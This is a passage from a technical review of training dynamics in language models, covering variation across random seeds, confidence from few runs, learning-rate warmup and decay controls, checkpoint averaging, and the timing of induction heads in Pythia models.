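Baherwani and colleagues examined individual runs from ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. They tested four abilities: copying a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. They dated each ability to when the correct next token became the model's top choice. Runs of the same size acquired the same ability at very different steps, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

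The jumps happen at different steps in different runs of the same size, which is good evidence that these changes are real. Those runs all followed the same learning-rate schedule, so an abrupt change in the learning rate would have produced jumps at the same step in every run. The schedule might still make the change easier at some times than at others, but it cannot explain the jumps by itself.

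Their transfer of attention patterns between checkpoints, described earlier, shows what the model was missing just before each jump. An attention head multiplies a matrix $S$, which sets how much each token draws from each earlier one, by a matrix $V$, which holds the information those tokens supply. The researchers transferred only $S$, so the earlier checkpoint kept its own $V$ and all its other parameters. They tried every head separately and chose those that most raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that had merely shifted attention towards the first token, which many heads use as a default.

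Changing the attention heads recovered most of the missing performance, and changing more heads recovered more of it. For copying, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy. Much of the mechanism was therefore already in place before the jump, but the model did not yet attend to the right places. The test is somewhat biased toward high recovery, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure recovery.

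Even within one run, performance on different examples of the copying task jumped at different steps, so averaging over a benchmark can hide abrupt changes just as averaging over seeds does. The examples still seem to share a mechanism. On average across seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the sets of important heads for two prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict, though in one run the overlap was barely above chance.

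An artificial task gives more direct evidence of why learning is abrupt. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each dependent on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in steps, each occurring when the model learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. The order and timing of the steps varied with the seed. When the researchers added a bias that directed the attention heads towards the right inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The plateaus and drops therefore came from the search for the attention patterns.

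They also retrained the 160-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps with Pythia's recipe, testing it every 10 steps. Some runs first trained briefly on artificial sequences. These runs tended to acquire the word-completion ability earlier than runs from scratch, even counting the extra tokens, although the main schedule was the same. They showed no consistent gain in continuing lists, and with four seeds the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

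### Runs that split into two groups

Some abilities are present in one run and absent in another at the end of training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this with far more seeds than usual and found that the results often form two separate groups. A gradual change in the share of runs in each group can then look like a sudden gain when researchers compare models of different sizes.

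For illustration, suppose a run scores 90 if it learns a skill and 10 if it does not, and larger models succeed more often:

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 26 | 10 |
| Second | 40% | 42 | 10 |
| Third | 60% | 58 | 90 |
| Largest | 80% | 74 | 90 |

The success rate and the mean rise evenly, but the most common score jumps from 10 to 90. If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 54% chance that the four scores show only a single upward jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. There is a 39% chance that the scores drop at least once as model size increases.

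Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that learned to add numbers. They trained 200 seeds at each model size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common accuracy across seeds jumped, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose much more evenly. On a counting task with 250 seeds, performance improved suddenly with model size for seed 93 and nearly linearly for seed 205. The seed number is arbitrary here, because the same number produces unrelated initial parameters in models of different sizes.

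In the addition task, part of the change with size was abrupt. No model succeeded with fewer than three layers when the researchers varied depth, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer when they varied width, but a group of successful runs appeared at those sizes. This seems to be a real minimum capacity. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above it, so an experimenter with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

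To study a larger model, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly published model family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. These models shared most of their starting parameters, so the experiment only partly imitates independent pretraining runs.

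Pass-or-fail scoring alone does not explain the two groups. They remained when the researchers measured the loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected a single group ($p<0.001$). The runs also formed two groups on the addition task when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer. The ordinary training loss showed only one group, so two runs can have nearly the same loss curve even though only one has the skill.

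### How much a few seeds can establish

If a boundary appears in a fraction $p$ of all runs that a recipe could produce, the chance of seeing it in all of $n$ independent runs is $p^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest rate that is compatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence:

$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

When some runs lack the boundary, the same reasoning uses the chance of seeing it at least as often as observed.

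| Runs that show the boundary | True rate is above |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |

Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five seeds of their two-layer model. From that count alone, those stages could therefore still be absent from up to 45% of further runs. On Baherwani and colleagues' copying task, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two larger sizes. That puts the success rate at each size above 74%, whereas a single run would rule out very few success rates.

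These figures assume that the researcher defined the boundary before looking at the curves. A detector that finds some bend in every noisy curve will find one in ten runs out of ten, so the bends must also occur at the same point in training to count as evidence of a real boundary. If each of five runs had one chance bend, equally likely to fall in any tenth of the run, all five would fall in the same tenth only once in 10,000 experiments. Close agreement in timing is strong evidence against chance, even with few seeds.

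A small number of seeds gives a poor estimate of how much a boundary's timing varies. If the timing follows a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times the value from ten. Even if the boundary appears within the same 1,000 steps in five runs, it may fall outside that range in a sixth.

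### What all the seeds share

In *PolyPythias*, a new seed changes the initial parameters, the contents of the batches and the passages themselves, because the program shuffles documents before joining them into passages. Everything else stays the same, including the warmup, the later decay, the batch size and the 154 steps at which each run saves a checkpoint. If the end of warmup bends a curve at step 1,430, it will do so in all ten runs. The table above would then correctly show the boundary as recurring, even though it is spurious. A gap between checkpoints that makes a slow change look sudden would also produce a spurious boundary in every run.

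Agreement between seeds therefore rules out chance as the cause of a stage boundary, but not the learning-rate schedule or the checkpoint spacing. Disagreement can be more useful, as with the copying ability, which appears at different steps in different seeds. The states in the *PolyPythias* training maps mostly change at similar steps across seeds, which is equally consistent with a shared schedule and a regular course of learning.

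Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, turned the variation between seeds into a measure of its own. They took five seeds at each of the five sizes and computed how much the models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta'})=\sum_{s}p_\theta(s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_{\theta'}(s)}$$

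Here $p_\theta(s)$ and $p_{\theta'}(s)$ are the probabilities that two models assign to the next token $s$. Averaged over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, the divergence went through four phases. It hardly changed until step 16, fell sharply until step 256 as the models learned the frequencies of single tokens, and rose sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that it fell slowly, at least in the larger models. The loss improved throughout, so between step 256 and about step 2,000 the models got better at prediction while their predictions became less alike.

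All the models share a warmup of 1,430 steps, which Fehlauer and colleagues warn may have introduced artefacts. The warmup probably explains much of the flat opening phase, because models that have barely moved can't converge or diverge much. By step 16, the cumulative learning rate equals about a tenth of one step at the peak rate, and by step 256 it equals about 23 such steps, although this measure understates early movement under Adam.

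The turn near step 2,000 is harder to interpret. Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so the turn could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Warmup ends in that range, and the turn also coincides with a rise in in-context learning. More seeds with the same recipe would not separate these explanations. A set of BERT models with different training showed a similar rise and slow fall in divergence, which is some evidence that the pattern is not specific to Pythia, but those models had no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000.

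The five seeds included seed 3, which at 410 million parameters is one of the two outlier runs with loss spikes. Seed 3 is in four of the ten pairs at that size, so the late divergence there may be larger than is typical.

### Separating initialisation from data order

A seed usually sets both the initial parameters and the data order, so repeating a run with different seeds cannot show which of them moves a boundary. Several experiments have varied the two separately, mostly to explain differences in final performance. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) combined every initialisation with every data order when adapting BERT to new tasks, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variation in final performance.

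Varying the initialisation and data order together produces only slightly more variation between runs than varying either alone. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. These estimates are rough, with five runs per condition, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found the same pattern with 4,000 runs per condition. In image classifiers trained for 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158% when only the initialisation varied and 0.160% when everything did.

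Either source alone produces nearly the full variation between seeds because training amplifies small differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single random bit in the initial parameters often caused nearly as much variation as choosing new parameters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different solutions, and that disturbances introduced later quickly became less effective.

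A normal-looking spread between runs does not prove that the data order varied. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which studied models that process images and text, the seed controlled the initial parameters but not the shuffle, because of how the program passed it on. All three runs in each group saw the same batches in the same order, yet their scores varied by an ordinary amount. In such an experiment, a poor shuffle like the one in Marin's run would shift the loss at the same step under every seed, and this agreement would look like confirmation of a real stage boundary.

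It may not be possible to attribute a run's outcome to its initialisation or its data order alone. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) takes the initialisations and data orders of ten pretraining runs and trains all 90 new combinations. How well a run generalised after fine-tuning barely predicted how well its initialisation did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initialisations (0.02). Good results therefore appear to depend on the combination, but each combination was trained only once, so other sources of noise could account for part of this.

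Few of these studies follow the course of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does, tracking which kinds of text contribute most to learning at each stage. It uses versions of the 160-million-parameter *PolyPythias* runs that differ only in initialisation or only in data order. The broad sequence stayed the same in both cases, with slightly larger deviations when the data order varied. The sequence therefore doesn't depend on one particular initialisation or data order, but these runs too share Pythia's learning-rate schedule.

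## Controls that separate the schedule from learning

If every run uses the same training recipe, running more seeds cannot show that the recipe caused a stage boundary, so researchers have to change the recipe. The most direct test of an early boundary is to repeat the start of training with a different warmup. Other controls only require plotting the results on a new time axis or averaging existing checkpoints.

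### Moving the end of warmup

If a run's warmup ends at step 2,000 and its score on a test bends upwards near step 2,200, researchers can check whether the schedule caused the bend by repeating the run with a different warmup length $W$. They should keep the initial parameters, data order, batch size and peak learning rate the same. They should also hold the learning rate constant from the end of warmup until well past the bend, because changing $W$ would change the shape of a cosine schedule and add a second difference between the runs.

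When the warmup length changes by $\Delta W$, a boundary that the end of warmup produces moves by $\Delta W$. As shown earlier, an event that follows cumulative learning rate moves by about $\Delta W/2$ if it falls after warmup in both runs, and one that follows tokens does not move. In the example, the original warmup counts as 1,000 steps at the peak rate, so the event comes after the equivalent of $2{,}200-1{,}000=1{,}200$ such steps. The predicted steps are:

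| Warmup length | If the boundary follows the end of warmup | If it follows cumulative learning rate | If it follows tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no boundary | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,700 | 2,200 |
| 2,000 (original) | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 4,000 | 4,200 | 3,100 | 2,200 |

If the event follows the cumulative clock, the 4,000-step warmup would put it at step $\sqrt{2\times4{,}000\times1{,}200}\approx3{,}100$. This is before warmup ends, so the half-shift rule no longer applies exactly.

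The change in warmup must be large compared with the checkpoint spacing. If researchers date each boundary to the midpoint between two checkpoints, the measured shift can be wrong by up to one full gap. The predictions lie $\Delta W/2$ apart, so researchers can reliably tell them apart only if the gap is smaller than $\Delta W/4$. For a change of 1,000 steps, checkpoints must be less than 250 steps apart.

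The boundary's timing also varies between seeds. If its step has a standard deviation of 200 across seeds, the shift between two single runs has a standard error of about 280 steps, which is too large to distinguish a shift of 500 steps from one of 1,000 with confidence. Five independent runs per warmup length reduce the standard error to about 130. The repeats can stop soon after the boundary. If the full run has 100,000 steps, fifteen repeats of 5,000 steps each use three quarters as much compute as the full run.

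A data change at a fixed token count or a change in checkpoint spacing can also produce a boundary that stays at the same step, so a fixed position does not prove that the boundary is genuine. A boundary that moves by the full $\Delta W$ may reflect a real ability that the model can learn only at the full rate, so researchers need to measure the ability directly in each run. A shift somewhat below $\Delta W/2$ is also hard to interpret, because early updates under Adam can move the parameters further than the cumulative clock assumes. Lengthening the warmup is safer than shortening it, because a shorter warmup can cause loss spikes, which would make the runs differ in stability as well as timing.

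### A warmup control in a diffusion model

*Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a 170-million-parameter model to fill in masked tokens and tested it on slots such as "the ___ of". They measured support by how often the model ranks tokens that occur in that slot in held-out text above equally common tokens that do not. The two frequency measures consider only the tokens that do occur. One checks whether the model's top choice is the most common of them, and the other checks whether it ranks pairs of them in the right order.

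The main runs had no warmup and used three seeds. For the control, the researchers added a 384-step warmup and kept the data, model and test slots the same, but they trained only one seed. These are the points, in millions of tokens, at which each measure had made 90% of its gain:

| Measure | No warmup, mean of three seeds | With warmup, one seed | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 116.3 | 186.8 | +70.5 |
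| Top choice | 234.3 | 191.7 | −42.6 |
| Pair ranking | 247.4 | 255.6 | +8.2 |

Support still came first, but its lead over the top-choice measure shrank from 118 million tokens to about 5 million, or 12 steps at 409,600 tokens per step. All the reported dates fall on multiples of 12 steps, so the two transitions were probably at neighbouring checkpoints.

The warmup covered 157 million tokens, so the cumulative clock predicts that any event after it will be delayed by 79 million tokens. The support transition came 70.5 million tokens later, close to the prediction. The pair-ranking transition hardly moved, as if it depended on the amount of text, and the top-choice transition came earlier than in any of the three runs without warmup.

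The way the researchers dated the transitions may explain part of this difference. They dated each one to the point where a run reached 90% of its own peak gain within the first 354 million tokens. When they trained one seed for longer, the top-choice score did not peak until 452 million tokens, so it was probably still rising when the shorter runs ended. If warmup lowered the score that a run reached by then, it also lowered the 90% threshold, and the run could cross it sooner. Using the same threshold for all runs would remove this problem. For the top-choice measure, that threshold could be a score of about 45%, which corresponds to 90% of the gain without warmup.

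The experiment shows that the support transition does not require the end of a warmup, since it also occurred without one, and that its timing depends on the schedule. Running more seeds would test whether the order is stable and would take little compute, since each run takes about four minutes on eight GPUs.

### A constant rate and a mid-run peak

Keeping the learning rate constant from the first step is a stronger intervention than moving one corner of the schedule, because no boundary can then come from the end of warmup or the start of decay. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model at a constant rate, but trained their regression model with a rate that changed throughout the run.

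| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | constant at 0.001 | rises linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000, then falls |
| Length (steps) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Checkpoints | every 10 steps | 190 in total |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Stage boundaries (steps) | 900; 6,500; 8,500; 17,000 | 1,000; 40,000; 126,000; 320,000 |

The language model's design rules out the schedule as the source of its four boundaries, and the dense checkpoints rule out a long gap in the record. The pace of training could still have drifted as the size of the weights changed. According to the earlier estimate for normalised layers, the weights take about 10,000 steps to reach a balance at this learning rate and weight decay, and three of the four boundaries come before then. A gradual drift in pace could change when the boundaries appear but is unlikely to produce a sudden change.

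The only corner in the middle of the regression model's learning-rate schedule is the peak at step 250,000. The nearest stage boundary comes 70,000 steps later, at step 320,000, so no boundary coincides with the peak, although this one could still be a delayed response to the falling rate. The same stages appeared with all five seeds, but every seed used the same schedule, so their agreement doesn't rule out the schedule as the cause.

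The changing rate also distorts the spacing of the boundaries. If the rate starts and ends near zero, the cumulative learning rate at each boundary is:

| Boundary (step) | Learning rate, as a share of the peak | Cumulative learning rate, in peak-rate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 40,000 | 16% | 3,200 |
| 126,000 | 50% | 31,800 |
| 320,000 | 72% | 185,200 |

The first value depends heavily on the exact starting rate, but the others suggest a test. When training is repeated at a constant rate of 0.003, the second boundary should appear near step 3,200 if it follows cumulative learning rate and near step 40,000 if it follows the number of examples seen. Each training run takes only 1 to 5 hours on Google's TPUs.

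A rising learning rate can also trigger instability partway through, even where the schedule has no corner. Hoogland and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. The ordinary curvature of the regression model's loss began to fall near step 20,000 and rose again from about step 120,000, although the learning rate was still increasing. Only one of the four boundaries was visible in the curvature. However, they did not measure the curvature after Adam's rescaling, which sets the stability limit.

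There is also direct evidence that the regression stages involve learning. The model first learned to predict without using the examples in its input, then learned to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. These changes are real, though the schedule may have determined when they occurred.

For such small models, measuring a boundary can take more compute than another training run. The two-layer language model took about 6 GPU-hours to train, while estimating its local learning coefficient at all the checkpoints took about 200. For the additional seeds, the researchers used fewer sampling chains and reduced measurement to about 2 TPU-hours per run.

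### Replotting against another clock

Replotting a curve against a different time axis needs no new training if the schedule is known. If the learning rate alone causes a bend in the curve, plotting against cumulative learning rate should straighten it. Plotting against tokens does the same for a bend caused by a change in batch size. But a new time axis only stretches or compresses the old one, so it can't remove a sudden jump or change the order of events.

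Researchers need at least two runs on different schedules to identify the right axis for measuring training progress, because an event in a single run has a position on every axis. They can then compare the runs to see on which axis the event occurs at the same position. A third schedule reduces the risk that the match is a coincidence.

Cumulative learning rate ignores the size of the weights, although larger weights reduce the effect of each update. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, therefore divide the learning rate by the norm of each weight matrix:

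$$\eta_t^{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta_t}{\lVert W_t\rVert}$$

One study trained pairs of models with the same initial parameters and data order but very different learning-rate schedules. After each step, it rescaled the second model's weights so that both models had the same effective learning rate. For example, if one model's learning rate was twice the other's at some step, its weights were also twice as large.

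The loss curves nearly coincided. Over 26 comparisons, the median difference was 0.0025 nats and no difference exceeded 0.005. Changing only the initialisation of a 124-million-parameter model produced a difference of 0.011, and changing only the data order produced one of 0.016. The runs had to be paired because variation between seeds would have hidden differences this small.

In some of these runs, the weight norm rose steadily or oscillated while the loss stayed almost the same as in the reference run. A training map made by fitting a hidden Markov model to weight norms could divide such runs into different states even though the models predicted text about equally well. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not fit training maps or compare individual abilities.

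The cumulative effective learning rate is a reasonable axis to try plotting training against, particularly for runs with weight decay. In one test, researchers removed weight decay and adjusted only the learning rate to restore the effective rate, and the loss stayed within 0.005 nats of the original on average. Anyone with a published model's checkpoints and schedule can estimate the cumulative rate, although each matrix has its own norm and therefore its own effective learning rate.

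The match also depends on the architecture and the schedule. Removing an extra normalisation step inside the attention heads raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052 nats. Also fixing the scale factors in the remaining normalisation layers raised it to 0.018 nats, slightly more than the variation between seeds. Rapid swings in the learning rate made the match worse. The comparisons exclude warmup, so they provide little support for using this clock to date the earliest boundaries.

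### Annealing a branch from each checkpoint

Checkpoints from before and during learning-rate decay contain different amounts of gradient noise. To compare them fairly, researchers can copy the model at each constant-rate checkpoint, anneal the copy by lowering its learning rate to near zero over a short period, and measure its loss, while the main run continues unchanged. If a late drop in the main run's loss comes only from reduced noise, the losses of the annealed copies should follow a smooth curve through the step at which the main run begins its decay. If the model learns something new at that step, the curve should bend there too.

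A branch also continues training, so its result reflects training over an interval rather than the model at a single step. For example, a branch might run from step 40,000 to step 44,000 and end with an ability that the main run lacked at step 40,000. If the main run also has the ability at step 44,000, ordinary training over those 4,000 steps was sufficient. If it does not, noise may have hidden the ability in the main run, or the lower learning rate may have helped the branch acquire it. A branch cannot fully separate these two explanations, because decay can let a network enter sharper regions of the loss landscape.

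Wen and colleagues found that the exact length of the decay made little difference as long as the decay took up about 10% of training and did not begin just after a loss spike. If each branch is a tenth as long as the training before it, annealing 20 evenly spaced checkpoints takes slightly more compute than the original run. Annealing only the checkpoints at powers of two takes about a fifth of the original run's compute, but leaves large gaps between the annealed checkpoints.

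Even a few branches take a lot of compute at the scale of commercial models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, estimates that four branches would have taken about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining budget. NVIDIA averaged checkpoints instead.

### Averaging weights instead

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints cancels much of their noise without further training. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explain why this resembles decay. Let $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ be successive checkpoints and $g_i$ the total update between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$, so that $\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-g_i$. If checkpoint $j$ has weight $c_j$ in the average and the weights add up to 1, then

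$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j$$

An equal average of five checkpoints weights the four updates between them by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, much like a linear decay. The match is only approximate because a real decay changes the model's position and therefore its later gradients, while an average reuses updates from the constant-rate run.

In the noisy quadratic described earlier, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 give an excess loss of 0.026. Averaging ten checkpoints taken 100 steps apart lowers this to 0.0026, because their noise is almost independent. A tenfold cut in the learning rate would have about the same effect. In a direction with a thousandth of the curvature, the noise takes about 10,000 steps to change, so these ten checkpoints would have nearly the same error and averaging would barely reduce it. This fits Tian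 and colleagues' finding that the period covered by the average matters more than the number of checkpoints in it.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether weight averaging can fully replace learning-rate decay. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested this on seven tasks, including translation and speech recognition. During training, averaged checkpoints performed much like a run with a faster decay. But averaging without decay gave worse final results on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied widely.

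Results for language models are more favourable. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared a constant learning rate plus averaging with separate cosine runs tuned for each training length. They chose the settings for a 150-million-parameter model after 13 billion tokens and kept them until 106 billion. Over that range, the averaged model's loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the cosine runs. With 300 million parameters, the averaged model did better than the cosine runs at every tested length from 26 to 106 billion tokens. These models were trained without weight decay, so the result may not hold for the usual recipe.

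Larger models show a similar pattern on benchmarks. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares averaged constant-rate checkpoints with a branch trained with real learning-rate decay over 250 billion tokens. The averaged models did better early in that period and about equally well later. Tian and colleagues took a 16-billion-parameter model already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and trained two branches on the same 400 billion tokens of new, high-quality data. The branch with a constant rate and averaging reached a mean benchmark score of 63.95, compared with 62.67 for the branch with decay. These scores come from the best checkpoint in each branch, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

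In *Nemotron 3 Super*, the best of three checkpoint averages scored 2–4 points higher than the latest single checkpoint during the constant-rate phase. Choosing the best of three each time inflates this advantage slightly. The gap closed as the learning rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens, as expected if averaging and decay remove much of the same noise. In tests on a smaller model, averaging beat actual learning-rate decay over about 500 billion tokens but not over 1 or 1.5 trillion.

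Averaging is therefore accurate enough to check a drop the size of the one in the earlier 60,000-step example, where decay accounted for about 0.07 nats, but not to attribute a difference of 0.005 nats to learning. A few annealed branches near the boundary would show how closely the averages match real decay in that run.

Averaging checkpoints also blurs the timing of changes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers a later model, describes averages over windows of 500 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 25 billion. If an ability appeared suddenly at 10 trillion tokens, the averages would mix checkpoints with and without it until 10.5 trillion. Meterez and colleagues used an exponential average with a half-life of 4% of the steps so far. At step 50,000, the weights in such an average have a mean age of about 2,900 steps. A sharp change in the individual checkpoints may therefore be real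 even if it becomes gradual after averaging.

Averaging a few checkpoints makes noisy benchmark curves easier to read. *MaP* (2025) reports clear improvements in stability from averaging 4 to 8 checkpoints saved 12.5 billion tokens apart. With four checkpoints, a correlation used to measure steady progress on the exam benchmark AGIEval rose from 0.579 to 0.845. But the steadier curve is not always more accurate, because averaging can hide a brief loss of ability.

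Averaging checkpoints that already exist takes little computation. Averaging during training instead requires memory for at least one more copy of the parameters, which *Through the River* (2025) identifies as an obstacle for large models.

### A fixed evaluation set

Annealing and averaging reduce noise but do not correct for a change in the text used to measure the loss. To correct for that, researchers should test every checkpoint on the same held-out passages, with the same passage length and prompts. If a new data mixture only made the training text easier, the boundary in the training loss will not appear in these tests. If the model changed, at least one of the test scores should change.

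Developers who switched to a new test set during training can often correct the comparison afterwards. The Agaram team, for example, used different held-out text before and after its data change. Scoring the last checkpoint from before the change on the later text would have shown, without any further training, how much of the 0.36-nat drop came from the new test set.

A fixed test set can still favour one kind of training data, so it helps to repeat the test with a different version. The discrete-diffusion experiment used a fixed collection of up to 8,192 test slots, and the researchers chose the incorrect tokens in three ways. Some choices made the test harder, but the support score rose at the same stage with all three, so the timing probably did not depend on one particular set of wrong answers.

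### Separating simultaneous changes

When two changes begin at the same step, no plot of the original run can separate their effects. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a typical case, in which the developers began learning-rate decay and switched to higher-quality data at the same point, after 20 of 25 trillion tokens. Averaged checkpoints can help estimate the effect of noise, but they also reflect training on the new data.

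A complete test needs four branches from the last shared checkpoint: one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both. Suppose their losses on a fixed evaluation set are:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| Learning-rate decay | 2.33 | 2.26 |

The new data alone lowers the loss by 0.04 nats and decay alone lowers it by 0.07, but together they lower it by 0.14. The remaining 0.03 comes from their interaction and cannot be attributed to either change alone. Tian and colleagues' two branches both use the new data, one with decay and the other with a constant rate and averaging. Comparing them shows how decay differs from averaging, but not what the new data contributed.

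The compute needed for controls grows quickly with the number of changes. The Agaram team changed the learning rate, the passage length and the data together for the last 13% of training. Testing all eight combinations would take seven more branches and 91% as much compute as the full run. Testing each change alone, plus a branch with no changes, would take four more branches and 52% as much compute, but would not show how pairs of changes interact. Starting the changes at different steps takes no extra compute and at least separates the points where each could cause a boundary, although the effect of the first may still be developing when the second begins.

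Shorter branches are often enough to test a single change. NVIDIA's developers repeated only the last 100 billion tokens of an earlier 25-trillion-token run to test the effect of a small set of programming problems. The repeat used 0.4% as much compute as the full run, and scores on several code benchmarks rose by one or two points. A short branch can miss effects that take longer to develop, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

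The developers also tested a change in numerical precision on its own. Starting at 19 trillion tokens, they trained a branch of *Nemotron 3 Super* with 8-bit numbers instead of the main run's mostly 4-bit format. The loss improved, but none of the benchmarks showed a lasting gain. If they had changed the precision in the main run, the loss curve could have shown a boundary at that point without any measurable change in the model's abilities.

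## The boundary near step 1,000 in the Pythia models

Researchers have placed several different changes near step 1,000 of the Pythia runs, including the formation of induction heads, a peak in how fast internal representations change, and the end of an early geometric phase. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released these models in *Pythia* for research on training, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models share the same training text, data order, learning-rate warmup and checkpoint grid. When several research groups find a boundary at the same step, this shared recipe could be the reason.

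### Where the warmup and the grid change

Each training step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a run lasts 143,000 steps. The learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps (the figure He and colleagues used when they reproduced the recipe), then decays along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The peak ranges from 0.001 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.00012 for the one with 12 billion.

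The developers saved a checkpoint at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Warmup ends after about 3 billion tokens, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so step 2,000 is the first checkpoint that can show any effect of its end. The gaps between checkpoints also stop growing in that interval. The last column below gives the sum of the learning rate over the steps between two checkpoints, expressed as the equivalent number of steps at the peak rate.

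| Interval (steps) | Gap (steps) | Learning rate at the end, as a share of the peak | Cumulative learning rate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 to 256 | 128 | 18% | 17 |
| 256 to 512 | 256 | 36% | 69 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 488 | 70% | 258 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 935 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

If a model moved in proportion to its learning rate, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints would grow almost fourfold in each of the first three comparisons and then level off. A plot of that distance would bend at step 2,000 even if the model learned nothing special there.

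Many studies use only some of the checkpoints, which widens the gaps further. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses 18 of the 154, including steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. *PolyPythias* reports no benchmark scores for step 2,000, so a change in scores between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could have happened anywhere in that range.

### Attention heads that form before warmup ends

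*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) follows both parts of the induction circuit, the previous-token head and the induction head, through 22 checkpoints of the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter models. In both models, the previous-token attention score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. The learning rate was still rising linearly at that point, so the end of warmup came too late to cause this change.

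The checkpoints are too far apart to show how abrupt the rise was. It took at most 488 steps, but over those steps the cumulative learning rate nearly quadrupled, from the equivalent of 92 steps at the peak rate to 350. The improvement could therefore have been fairly gradual relative to the cumulative learning rate.

Induction followed between about 1 and 4 billion tokens, and warmup ended within that window. This overlap casts little doubt on the ability itself, because the two-layer model described earlier formed induction heads at a constant learning rate. However, it does mean that the timing near step 1,000 applies only to this training recipe.

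*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also dates induction heads to about step 1,000, in seven Pythia models. Function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in a prompt, appeared near step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. The study used eight checkpoints per model, so both dates are rough. But the learning-rate schedule has no corner anywhere near step 16,000, and such a gradual rise can occur without one.

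For *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), researchers retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000, because the released checkpoints were too far apart. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the model's treatment of one repeated sequence became more closely tied to its treatment of the other. The closer checkpoints give a much better record of the order of events, but only for a single learning-rate schedule.

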